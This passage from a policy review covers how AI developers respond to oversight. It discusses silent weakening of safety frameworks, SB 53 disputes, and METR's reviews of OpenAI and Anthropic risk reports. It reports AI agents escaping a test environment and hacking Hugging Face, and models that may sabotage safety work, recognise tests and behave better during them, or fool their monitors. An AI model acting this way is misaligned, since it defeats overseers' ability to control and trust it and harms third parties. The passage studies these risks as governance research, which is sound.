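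Publicity seems to matter less than one might expect. INPO is effective without it, while the FAA has openly disagreed with the NTSB for years. In both cases, as with the mine owners who had to list safety violations, the effect of criticism probably depends on its audience. A chief executive who hears a bad rating in front of competitors may feel more pressure than a regulator whose refusal to follow a recommendation is listed in a public database.

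Recipients who have a duty to reply to advice reliably do so, but they don't reliably act on it. In six of the seven cases that the NTSB had to explain to Congress, the recipient replied that it had already dealt with the problem, and the NTSB disagreed. The duty to reply is useful mainly because it gives reviewers and the public a specific claim to check. It loses that value if nobody checks the claim, or if the recipient's own verdict is entered directly into the statistics.

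The effect of repetition is hard to assess because all these bodies follow up in some way. The useful difference may be how they treat unresolved criticism. The NTSB can keep a criticism open for 18 years, and a bank's shortcoming can become a deficiency in the next round, whereas Meta can declare a recommendation complete and stop reporting on it.

These records don't prove what causes adoption. Even if each of the four features could only be present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the records cover a handful. The features also occur together. Living wills combine legal duties, detailed feedback, regular rounds and heavy sanctions, so their success can't be credited to any one of them. The bodies also ask for different things, and simplifying a bank may be easier than equipping thousands of aircraft. Finally, legislators may attach sanctions to problems they already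 expect organisations to be able to solve, in which case strong sanctions and high adoption would go together even if the sanctions had no effect.

Comparisons within a single body avoid some of these difficulties. Researchers could track deficiencies and shortcomings that concern the same subject at the same bank, or compare the NTSB's requests to a regulator for a new rule with its requests to the same regulator for a memo. A body that reviewed AI developers could make such comparisons much easier by recording, from the start, how much it expects each recommendation to cost and what evidence would show that the developer had carried it out.

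## Content studies of AI developers' published safety documents

Researchers have used *content analysis* to study AI developers' safety documents, scoring them against a checklist or comparing each version with the one before. They do not have decades of records on how developers responded to a reviewer's advice, as the NTSB does for transport. Content analysis covers only what developers publish, so it can miss what they do in practice. For example, a company that deleted a promise to let outside experts test its models may still be inviting them.

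### Scores for safety frameworks and for openness

In 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, calls this the most thorough assessment to date. But each score applies to one version of a framework, and companies keep revising theirs. Two of the twelve did so during the study. Stelling and colleagues listed those changes, but observed that without a changelog an outsider can't tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it.

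*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. Only part of the score concerns safety. The rest covers matters such as training data, energy use and how people use the models. The average score rose in the index's second edition and fell in this one, the third.

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Average score |
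|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | Reports from 7 companies, the researchers' own search for the other 6 | 40.7 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from a change in method. The researchers began asking companies for reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. On average, each company released new information on 16.6 indicators. A request with no legal force therefore led to a large change in what companies reported within seven months, but nobody checked whether any company's practice also changed.

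The fall in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Some of the fall did reflect reduced disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Of the companies in both editions, Amazon lost 2 points, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37.

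Companies disclose less about the computing power used to train their models than about most other subjects, even though outsiders know they have the figure. Under the theory of unravelling, customers would assume the worst about a silent company, and companies would start to publish. Perhaps customers don't care about this number. Five of the biggest developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all scored in the middle, and Wan and colleagues similarly suggest that these companies seem to want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a very good one.

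Companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher on the index than those that hadn't, mostly because they published more about topics such as usage policies. This could easily be a selection effect, since a company that is already open gives up less by signing. The index can't show any effect of SB 53's duties because scoring ended before October 2025.

### Tracing promises from one version to the next

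Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, studied how the same twelve developers' frameworks changed between versions, using every public version and whatever each company had published about its revisions. Seven of the companies had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

A commitment is any statement by the company about what it does, will do or may do. Zhu counted a change to a commitment as *material* if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a result. For example, replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a paragraph is not.

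Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn about each material change. If the account made clear what had changed and in which direction, the change was *announced*. If it named the subject but not the direction or substance, the change was *partly announced*. Otherwise the change was *silent*. The *silent revision rate* has a strict and a lenient form:

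strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

In Microsoft's February 2026 revision, for example, Zhu found 21 material changes, of which Microsoft had announced 3, partly announced 5 and not announced 13 at all. The strict rate is therefore 18 ÷ 21, or 86%, and the lenient rate is 13 ÷ 21, or 62%. In one of the partly announced changes, Microsoft went from promising a discussion of improvements to the framework every six months to promising one every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which disclosed that the timetable had changed but not that the discussions would be less frequent.

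Companies published an account of eight of the twelve revisions. The other four were all by xAI and have no rate because xAI published no account of them.

| Revision | Date of new version | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | October 2024 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | April 2025 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | September 2025 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
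| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | February 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | February 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | April 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | April 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | July 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

In its old framework, OpenAI committed to enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The new framework left this to the company's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capabilities, but one definition no longer included its only number, a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

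Silent changes are still public, because the company published the new text and anyone can compare it with the old. Zhu makes no claim about motives. The rate depends on how finely the researcher divides a document. When Zhu counted sections with material changes instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49%.

### Weaker promises, described more vaguely

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. That figure excludes 173 new commitments. With them included, just under half of all material changes were weakenings. Anthropic's version 3.0, for example, weakened or removed 56 commitments and strengthened only 4, but it also added 26. Whether the new framework is weaker overall depends on how much the new commitments matter, which a count doesn't measure. Zhu also classed changes that strengthened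 a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another as weakenings. Without those mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses nine AI companies, concluded in its latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels. KQED reported this finding in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

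On the strict standard, companies failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient standard, the rates were nearly the same (33% and 30%). Companies were about as likely to omit a strengthening altogether as a weakening, but they tended to be vaguer about the weakenings they mentioned. Companies disclosed some weakenings clearly. For example, Meta used to say that it would not release a model it rated as high-risk. It now says it will release such a model once safeguards have reduced the risk, and Meta reports the change in its changelog.

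### How far to trust the coding

AI models did much of the coding. Claude first coded all 710 commitments. Zhu checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after a spot check of 45 produced one correction. Claude then coded the full set three more times. For 249 commitments, at least one of these runs differed from Zhu's codes, so Zhu examined all 249 again.

The second check lowered the strict rate only slightly, from 67% to 64%, but it lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30%. Many changes first counted as silent were reclassified as partly announced. The claim that companies fail to fully identify most changes is therefore much more reliable than any estimate of how many they omit completely.

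Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. Researchers often measure agreement between coders with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On whether a change was material, the models agreed with Zhu almost perfectly, with alphas of 0.94 and 1.00. On whether the company had announced the change, alpha was only about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partly announced, which affects the strict rate. But the models' strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

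No other person coded the documents independently, and all the models came from Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Zhu has published the documents and every coding decision, so others can repeat the coding by hand.

### A duty to list changes

California requires developers to publish a justification when they make a material change to their frameworks. Signatories of the EU Code must give the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that neither rule is enough, because a company can explain why it revised a document without saying which promises it altered. Microsoft, for example, cites regulatory obligations as a reason but doesn't say what it changed. If a promise has been weakened, an auditor who works from the current text will check the company against the weaker version without knowing there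 was a stronger one.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and the direction of each change. They could comply by publishing a *redline*, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision Zhu traced. The one redline Zhu examined in detail marked all five material changes in that revision, but the accompanying changelog and version history did not fully identify two of them.

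Longer explanations don't seem to help. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 ran to more than 14,000 words but left two-thirds of the material changes unidentified or only partly identified. The evidence that ordinary lists do better is thin. The strict failure rate was 61% where companies itemised their changes and 70% where they described them in prose, but with eight revisions that gap could be chance.

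The duty would burden companies very little, but it might add less than Zhu hopes. Anyone with both versions can make a redline with ordinary software, although it would mark punctuation fixes as prominently as deleted safeguards. Getting the old version is harder. Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive, and Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance framework, so nobody can check that document's changelog. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version label. In one of these replacements, in March 2025, Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only match the most advanced ones. Requiring companies to keep old versions online would solve much of this.

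### The G7's voluntary reports

Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023. Companies that make or use advanced AI answer 39 questions about how they manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. It encourages companies to update their reports every year.

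By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports under the HAIP framework, including nine from Japan and seven from the United States. They ranged from developers of large models to telephone companies and firms with fewer than ten employees. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read all 24 reports, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people involved. They note that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to develop the framework submitted a report.

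The OECD analyses the answers as a group. Bogen and colleagues describe no stage at which anyone questions a company about its report or replies to it, so this is self-reporting without review. Reports ran from 9 to 60 pages and, as one would expect without review, most answers were general and hard to verify. Companies described their testing programmes but rarely gave figures such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate what they were doing from what they planned to do. Some large developers, which face the most public scrutiny and could have answered most fully, mainly pointed to documents they had already published.

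Some organisations found the exercise useful internally because it helped them clarify who was responsible for what and find gaps. This is the kind of learning that Creamer and Simmons expected from states' reports. But this evidence comes from volunteers describing their own experience, and a company that finds a gap may not fill it. Some participants objected when researchers at the University of Tokyo proposed scoring or ranking the reports.

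Bogen and colleagues want companies to state which parts of a report an independent party has audited and to explain how their procedures have changed over time. Those explanations would provide some direct evidence on whether reporting affects practice, although companies would be assessing themselves.

### What a confidential report could contain

SB 53's summaries of internal-use risk are confidential, so content analysts can't study them, and the law doesn't specify what information about internal models the summaries must contain. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of such information in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The list covers models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code, even if the public can use them too.

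The questions cover capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. They include what share of the changes to the company's training software a human expert reviews, whether models usually run for minutes, hours or days without human guidance, and whether the company has tested a model's ability to consistently fool the systems that monitor it. Sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted outsiders, while the public would get a summary.

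Several of these questions call for a number that describes practice. If a developer reported that experts reviewed 80% of changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, the regulator would know that practice had changed, provided the figures were true. Without such figures, the developer could say that it "maintains appropriate oversight" in both quarters. Nobody has tested the proposal, and companies have an obvious reason to resist it. Charnock and colleagues accept that a regulator may dislike what it reads even if the information is kept confidential.

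### Alleged violations since January 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so outsiders can now accuse a company that doesn't of breaking the law. By February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had made this accusation against OpenAI, as Nolan (2026) describes in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model whose cybersecurity risk it rated as high. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards on such models to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards.

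OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and said its tests suggested that this one couldn't. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. It also acknowledged having no definitive test for that kind of independence. The Midas Project answered that OpenAI should have settled the meaning before the release. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

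The case shows that the law has made it riskier for a company to depart from its own document, but that a company can defend itself with its interpretation of what it wrote. Developers could reduce the risk further by writing less precisely. Zhu found that developers repeatedly removed numbers from the thresholds in their frameworks. In June 2026, xAI replaced a rule that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test with a general criterion of acceptable risk. It isn't clear that the law was the reason, since Google DeepMind removed its number in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

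A more serious case began in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI did not have to tell the state, because the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold and, according to KQED, the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI announced the incident publicly anyway, after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

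On 16 November California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. He calls the company's safety promises deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts, redacted messages and "a smattering of publicly available information" (CyberScoop, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). None of these reports mentions a claim under SB 53.

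OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has been open about the incident and is cooperating with the state. If Bonta's allegations are right, a researcher who coded OpenAI's documents would have recorded a commitment to strict oversight, with no way of knowing that it wasn't true. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the hack by strengthening its controls on agents and better isolating its test environments. That would be a change in practice, but it followed a public failure rather than a report or a review.

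### Whether documents improved once the law required them

The laws have almost certainly led developers to publish new documents. Anthropic issued a compliance framework on 19 December 2025, and one section follows SB 53's wording almost exactly. xAI published a new version of its own framework on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect.

California's AB 2013, a law that requires companies to post a summary of the data used to train their models, had a similar result. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all posted one. Anthropic gave the most detail, while OpenAI and Google wrote brief, general statements. Shen and colleagues judged that none of the three summaries was specific enough to lead to changes in how companies handle data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade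 secrets.

*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined documentation on Hugging Face, where people share AI models and datasets, and counted 1,394 pages in English that named the EU's AI Act. On 1,128 of them (81%), the publisher mainly stated who was responsible for complying, without explaining how they complied. Publishers can comply without naming the Act, so this count doesn't measure how many obey it. Few of these publishers are frontier developers.

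*MÖVE* (2026), a German study of AI models for public services, offers one sign that writing for the law can improve documentation. It scored the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the AI Act, and the average was 64% of the maximum. The best score, 90%, went to Apertus 70B, a Swiss model whose makers designed it with the Act in mind. But a team that plans to comply with a law before building its model probably cares about documentation anyway.

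Zhu's study allows the most direct comparison over time. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards, so companies did not become clearer about what they had changed. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made companies less clear. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a rate for both periods. Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%, and Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision, but xAI published no account of it. SB 53 requires a justification for material changes but doesn't define the term, so Zhu's count doesn't establish a violation.

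Microsoft explained one change itself. It had promised to discuss improvements every six months, but said it had altered its timetable to match its regulatory obligations. SB 53 and the EU Code both require a review only once a year. If we take the changelog at face value, the legal minimum led a company that had been doing more to promise less. A researcher who checked only whether companies met the yearly requirement would have missed this.

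None of these studies can separate the effect of the law from other causes. Models became much more capable in the same months, incidents drew public attention, and the duties in California and Europe came close together. The largest developers operate in both places, so no similar group was exempt from all the new rules. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties under SB 53, but there are few of them and they differ from the largest developers in many other ways.

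Researchers could make a better comparison within the documents, between the topics SB 53 requires a framework to cover and those it doesn't. If developers strengthened their commitments only on the required topics after January 2026, the law would be a likely reason, because public pressure or a new model should have affected both groups. Zhu's published data would be a good starting point. However, companies might shift effort from the other topics to the required ones, and the comparison would then exaggerate how much the law had improved the documents as a whole.

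## Case studies of outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Researchers can't tell by comparing published documents whether a company ran the tests it describes, but outsiders who read the unredacted report and question the staff have a better chance of finding out. Since the summer of 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed a set of OpenAI's safety tests and all or part of four of Anthropic's risk reports. These reviews are the most direct evidence on whether non-binding feedback changes what AI developers do. But both companies volunteered, and the developers most likely to resist advice may never ask for a review.

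### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. OpenAI can't withdraw such a model or add safeguards later, so before the release its staff retrained gpt-oss-120b, as an attacker might, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They then tested whether it reached the level of danger that OpenAI's safety framework calls "High". While still developing this method, they showed it to METR and two other outside reviewers.

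METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which a model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which an earlier OpenAI model had not outscored human experts. If the test was faulty, OpenAI could misjudge whether a model was dangerous.

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response | Kind of change |
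|---|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable scores | Fixed faults that had inflated the scores and tested all the models again | Practice |
| Retrain the model on material more like ProtocolQA | Added a set of procedures with deliberate errors | Practice |
| Show how scores rise when a model gets more attempts | Published this for one test | Report |
| State what money, skill and data the imagined attacker has | Defined these in its paper | Report |
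| Separate refusals from inability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Mostly report |
| Publish the criteria for rating a model "High" | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria | Report, in part |

OpenAI was most willing to improve tests it was already running. By METR's count, it adopted five of seven recommendations on getting the model to perform at its best and two of six for additional tests. It met one of three requests for information and did not adopt the one safeguard METR proposed. The total was eight of 17 (47%), though METR reports that OpenAI counted nine, probably because it included the request for criteria, which METR considered only partly met.

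OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) combines the recommendations of METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. These figures don't quite match METR's. By its own count, METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. That leaves five from the other reviewers, so at most 11 could have been urgent. OpenAI and METR must have divided or labelled some of the recommendations differently.

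An appendix to the card describes ten changes. Six altered the testing, for instance by adding a new troubleshooting test that could not have been in a model's training data. The other four mainly improved how OpenAI explained or presented its results.

OpenAI also explained why it had declined three urgent recommendations. It did not use a more elaborate testing set-up for every evaluation because it had already tried this on some and expected little gain from the rest. One reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA as an imperfect guide to real laboratory work, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests missed. OpenAI also decided against comparing how often different models refuse, since its earlier tests suggested this would reveal little. These reasons are specific enough for a reviewer to dispute. The card doesn't explain why OpenAI declined the other recommendations,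 although OpenAI told METR why it had declined METR's advice.

OpenAI limited the review in ways that made a high acceptance rate easier to reach. Recommendations had to concern the testing, relate to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days using data OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

The request for criteria would have limited OpenAI's freedom the most. OpenAI replied that it rates models through "a holistic process". After METR raised the matter again, OpenAI disclosed that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. Publishing a threshold would have made it harder to rate the next model leniently, whereas better training data affected only the tests OpenAI was running at the time. OpenAI readily made the easy changes and declined the one that would have constrained its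 later ratings, as we would expect from the worked example of the faulty filter.

### A wrong answer about training

Anthropic published its first risk report in October 2025, as practice for when its own policy would require one. The report covered *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible.

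METR had begun its review ten weeks earlier, when Anthropic shared a draft of the report. It then sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One concerned the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which Anthropic checks for signs of bad intentions. Some kinds of training can make this reasoning less reliable evidence of those intentions. Anthropic first told METR that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the amount might not have been negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records the exchange.

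Anthropic then corrected its report. It acknowledged that its staff had misunderstood one another on this point until METR's questions revealed the confusion, and that working with METR had sped up some changes in practice. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) says the exercise supported changes to training meant to make models' written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

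This is the clearest case of a review changing a frontier developer's practice as well as its report. The admission was embarrassing, which makes it more credible. But the account of the new training comes from Anthropic, and the change can't be attributed to METR alone because an internal team was reviewing the same report. The episode fits the managerial view, in which organisations fall short because they don't know enough. Anthropic already had the information internally, and a precise question was enough to get the company to look for it.

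The case also shows how easily the mistake could have gone unnoticed. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them privately, but METR had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

The number of issues in METR's review also fell, from six significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft to three significant and nine minor in the final version. METR says Anthropic addressed many of the earlier issues, in the report or in conversation. METR agreed that the risk was low and considered the evidence strong enough overall to support that conclusion.

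### Fewer objections, the same recommendations

On 11 February 2026, Anthropic gave METR a sabotage report on its new model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR returned a draft review two weeks later, and Anthropic sent back a revised report in six days. METR published a review of each version, so anyone can see what changed between them.

| | First version, 11 February | Revised version, 3 March |
|---|---|---|
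| Significant issues | 8 | 6 |
| Minor issues | 15 | 9 |
| Recommendations | 9 | 9 |

The eight issues METR dropped were about Anthropic's arguments and wording. For example, Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would most likely come from one stage of a model's training, and METR had objected that other stages could produce them too. All nine recommendations reappear in METR's review of the revised report. A developer can rewrite an argument in six days but can rarely build a new test that quickly, so the second review could show little besides changes to the report.

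METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. But METR thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It was uncertain, for instance, whether Anthropic's tests would reveal a model with dangerous goals, because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it. METR also found little evidence on the limits of what the model could do. It said it would have been less confident without evidence that emerged only after Anthropic released the model, when the public used it for weeks without a major incident.

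Anthropic's private answers to METR persuaded it to drop or downgrade several issues. In those answers, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its experiments had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse on it than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained uncaught errors.

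### The missing answer in a staff survey

Anthropic had also published a broader risk report in February 2026, and METR reviewed its section on automated research, which covers the risk that a model able to do scientists' work could speed up dangerous research, including research on AI itself. Anthropic rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low. Its models by then passed most of the tests it had used to measure research ability, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to its tools, replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

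Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. At first, three had called it likely and two had called it already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either misjudged the threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its March review, METR had criticised these follow-ups but accepted that all five had changed their answers. For the May review, Anthropic supplied the survey questions and more detail about the follow-ups, which showed that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR therefore criticised Anthropic for counting a missing response as a negative one.

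The design of the survey matters more than one answer out of 16. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would both have ticked it, so even 16 such answers could not support a rating of "very low". Anthropic also followed up only with people who had given worrying answers. Nobody asked the other 11 whether they had been too optimistic, so the number of worrying answers was more likely to fall than to rise.

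METR objected to the argument as well as the survey. Anthropic had focused on whether a model could fully automate AI research. METR pointed out that AI that greatly sped up research could also be dangerous, even if people still chose the direction of the research.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate and that METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on that evidence alone. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests and on the fact that nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field in months of public use.

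METR again published two versions of its review. In the updated version, METR had no remaining objection to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but it assumed that Anthropic would correct the account of the survey. METR therefore gave credit for a change that Anthropic had not yet made to its report, much as the NTSB can accept a reply that only describes a plan. METR disclosed this, told readers to rely on the original review, and promised another update if the published correction differed in any important way from what it had assumed. Both versions include METR's criticisms of the survey's design and of the argument.

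### From "very low" to "low"

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The misalignment section is more than 60 pages long. In it, Anthropic sets out eight main claims, describes its monitoring in an appendix, and acknowledges limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. METR had pressed the point about test recognition in 2025 and again in March 2026.

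Anthropic also disclosed several lapses, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In one, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training had exposed models' written reasoning to grading, the kind of pressure METR had asked about in 2025. The change in practice after the pilot therefore either came too late for some models or was not fully maintained. Anthropic was still more candid than before, and METR had advised it in 2025 to document incidents more thoroughly and share them with reviewers.

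METR published its response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers guessed that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they judged its monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested.

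METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating in all four reviews, but it relied less and less on Anthropic's evidence. In October 2025 it found that evidence sufficient. By May 2026 it was relying on evidence from outside the report, and by October 2026 on the models' limited abilities. Anthropic's reports may have become less convincing, or arguments of the same quality may have become less convincing as models improved. Neither an acceptance rate nor a count of how often reviewer and developer agreed would show this shift. If the models' limited abilities were the main reason for the low risk, METR's agreement could end with the next model, even if Anthropic kept every safeguard in place.

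### Which recommendations came back

If a reviewer repeats a recommendation, the developer has probably not fully adopted it. But a recommendation's absence from a later review doesn't show that the developer adopted it, because METR's reviews covered different subjects and the recommendation may no longer have been relevant.

| METR's recommendation | First made | In later reviews | What followed | Kind of change |
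|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid training that makes a model's written reasoning less reliable | October 2025 | Not repeated as a recommendation in March 2026 | Anthropic reported changes to training, then disclosed a related lapse in August 2026 | Practice, but incomplete |
| Build tests that can establish what a model is unable to do | October 2025 | Repeated in March 2026 | Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff | Neither, by May 2026 |
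| Study whether models recognise tests | October 2025 | Repeated in March 2026 | Anthropic listed this as a limitation in August 2026 | Report |
| Check how well monitoring works | October 2025 | Repeated in broader form in March 2026 | Anthropic included evaluations of its monitoring in the August report | Report, and probably practice |
| Document incidents | October 2025 | In March 2026 METR asked for trends in warning signs | Anthropic disclosed several lapses in August 2026 | Report |
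| Predict in advance what models will be able to do | October 2025 | In March 2026 METR still found too few testable predictions | Anthropic's revisions in March met one related objection | Report |
| Monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instead of 10% | March 2026 | In October 2026 METR judged monitoring weaker than it appeared | Anthropic still had gaps in its monitoring in October 2026 | Unclear |
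| Improve the staff survey and report other measures of AI progress | May 2026 | The October 2026 review covered a different section | Anthropic gave METR internal data for a separate study | Unclear |

Some of the evidence on monitoring comes from the plan to sell shares to the public that Anthropic filed with the SEC on 26 October 2026. Such filings carry higher stakes than a risk report because investors can sue over misleading statements in them. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, the company acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover every internal and external deployment and could miss subtle misbehaviour. Anthropic may have raised coverage well above 10% and still had to write this, so the filing shows only that coverage was incomplete.

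Changes to reports are easier to find in this table than changes to practice, partly because outsiders can see the reports. The recommendation for better tests of what models can't do suggests another reason, which is that changing a report takes less work. A developer can add a paragraph on a limitation in an afternoon, but a test hard enough to show what a capable model can't do takes months to build, and models may pass it soon afterwards. METR maintained in March that such tests were still feasible, so it didn't accept difficulty as a full excuse.

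None of the reviews measured whether harm changed. The catastrophes they cover have not happened, and the reviewers had no count of smaller incidents from which to estimate a trend.

### Access, redactions and vetoes

In each of these reviews, the developer decided what METR could see and had some control over what it published.

| Review | What METR could see | The developer's rights | How the developer used them |
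|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, 2025 | Draft paper, descriptions of training data, test transcripts, a meeting with staff | Approval of METR's text | Had METR remove a reference to an earlier draft |
| Anthropic's pilot, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal review, written answers, staff | Review before publication | No changes |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redaction and a general veto | Had METR reword one minor issue |
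| Anthropic's section on automated research, May 2026 | Private supplement, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions |
| Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and a general veto | No redactions; minor changes of wording after feedback |

The companies used these rights sparingly. Anthropic let METR call its evidence "far from adequate" six days before Anthropic filed to sell shares, though it could have blocked the statement. For the two reviews published in March and May 2026, it also let METR tell the public from the start that a review was under way. This made the veto harder to use quietly, because people would have asked what happened to the review. In Dye's terms, the public knew that METR had information, so they would have taken silence as bad news.

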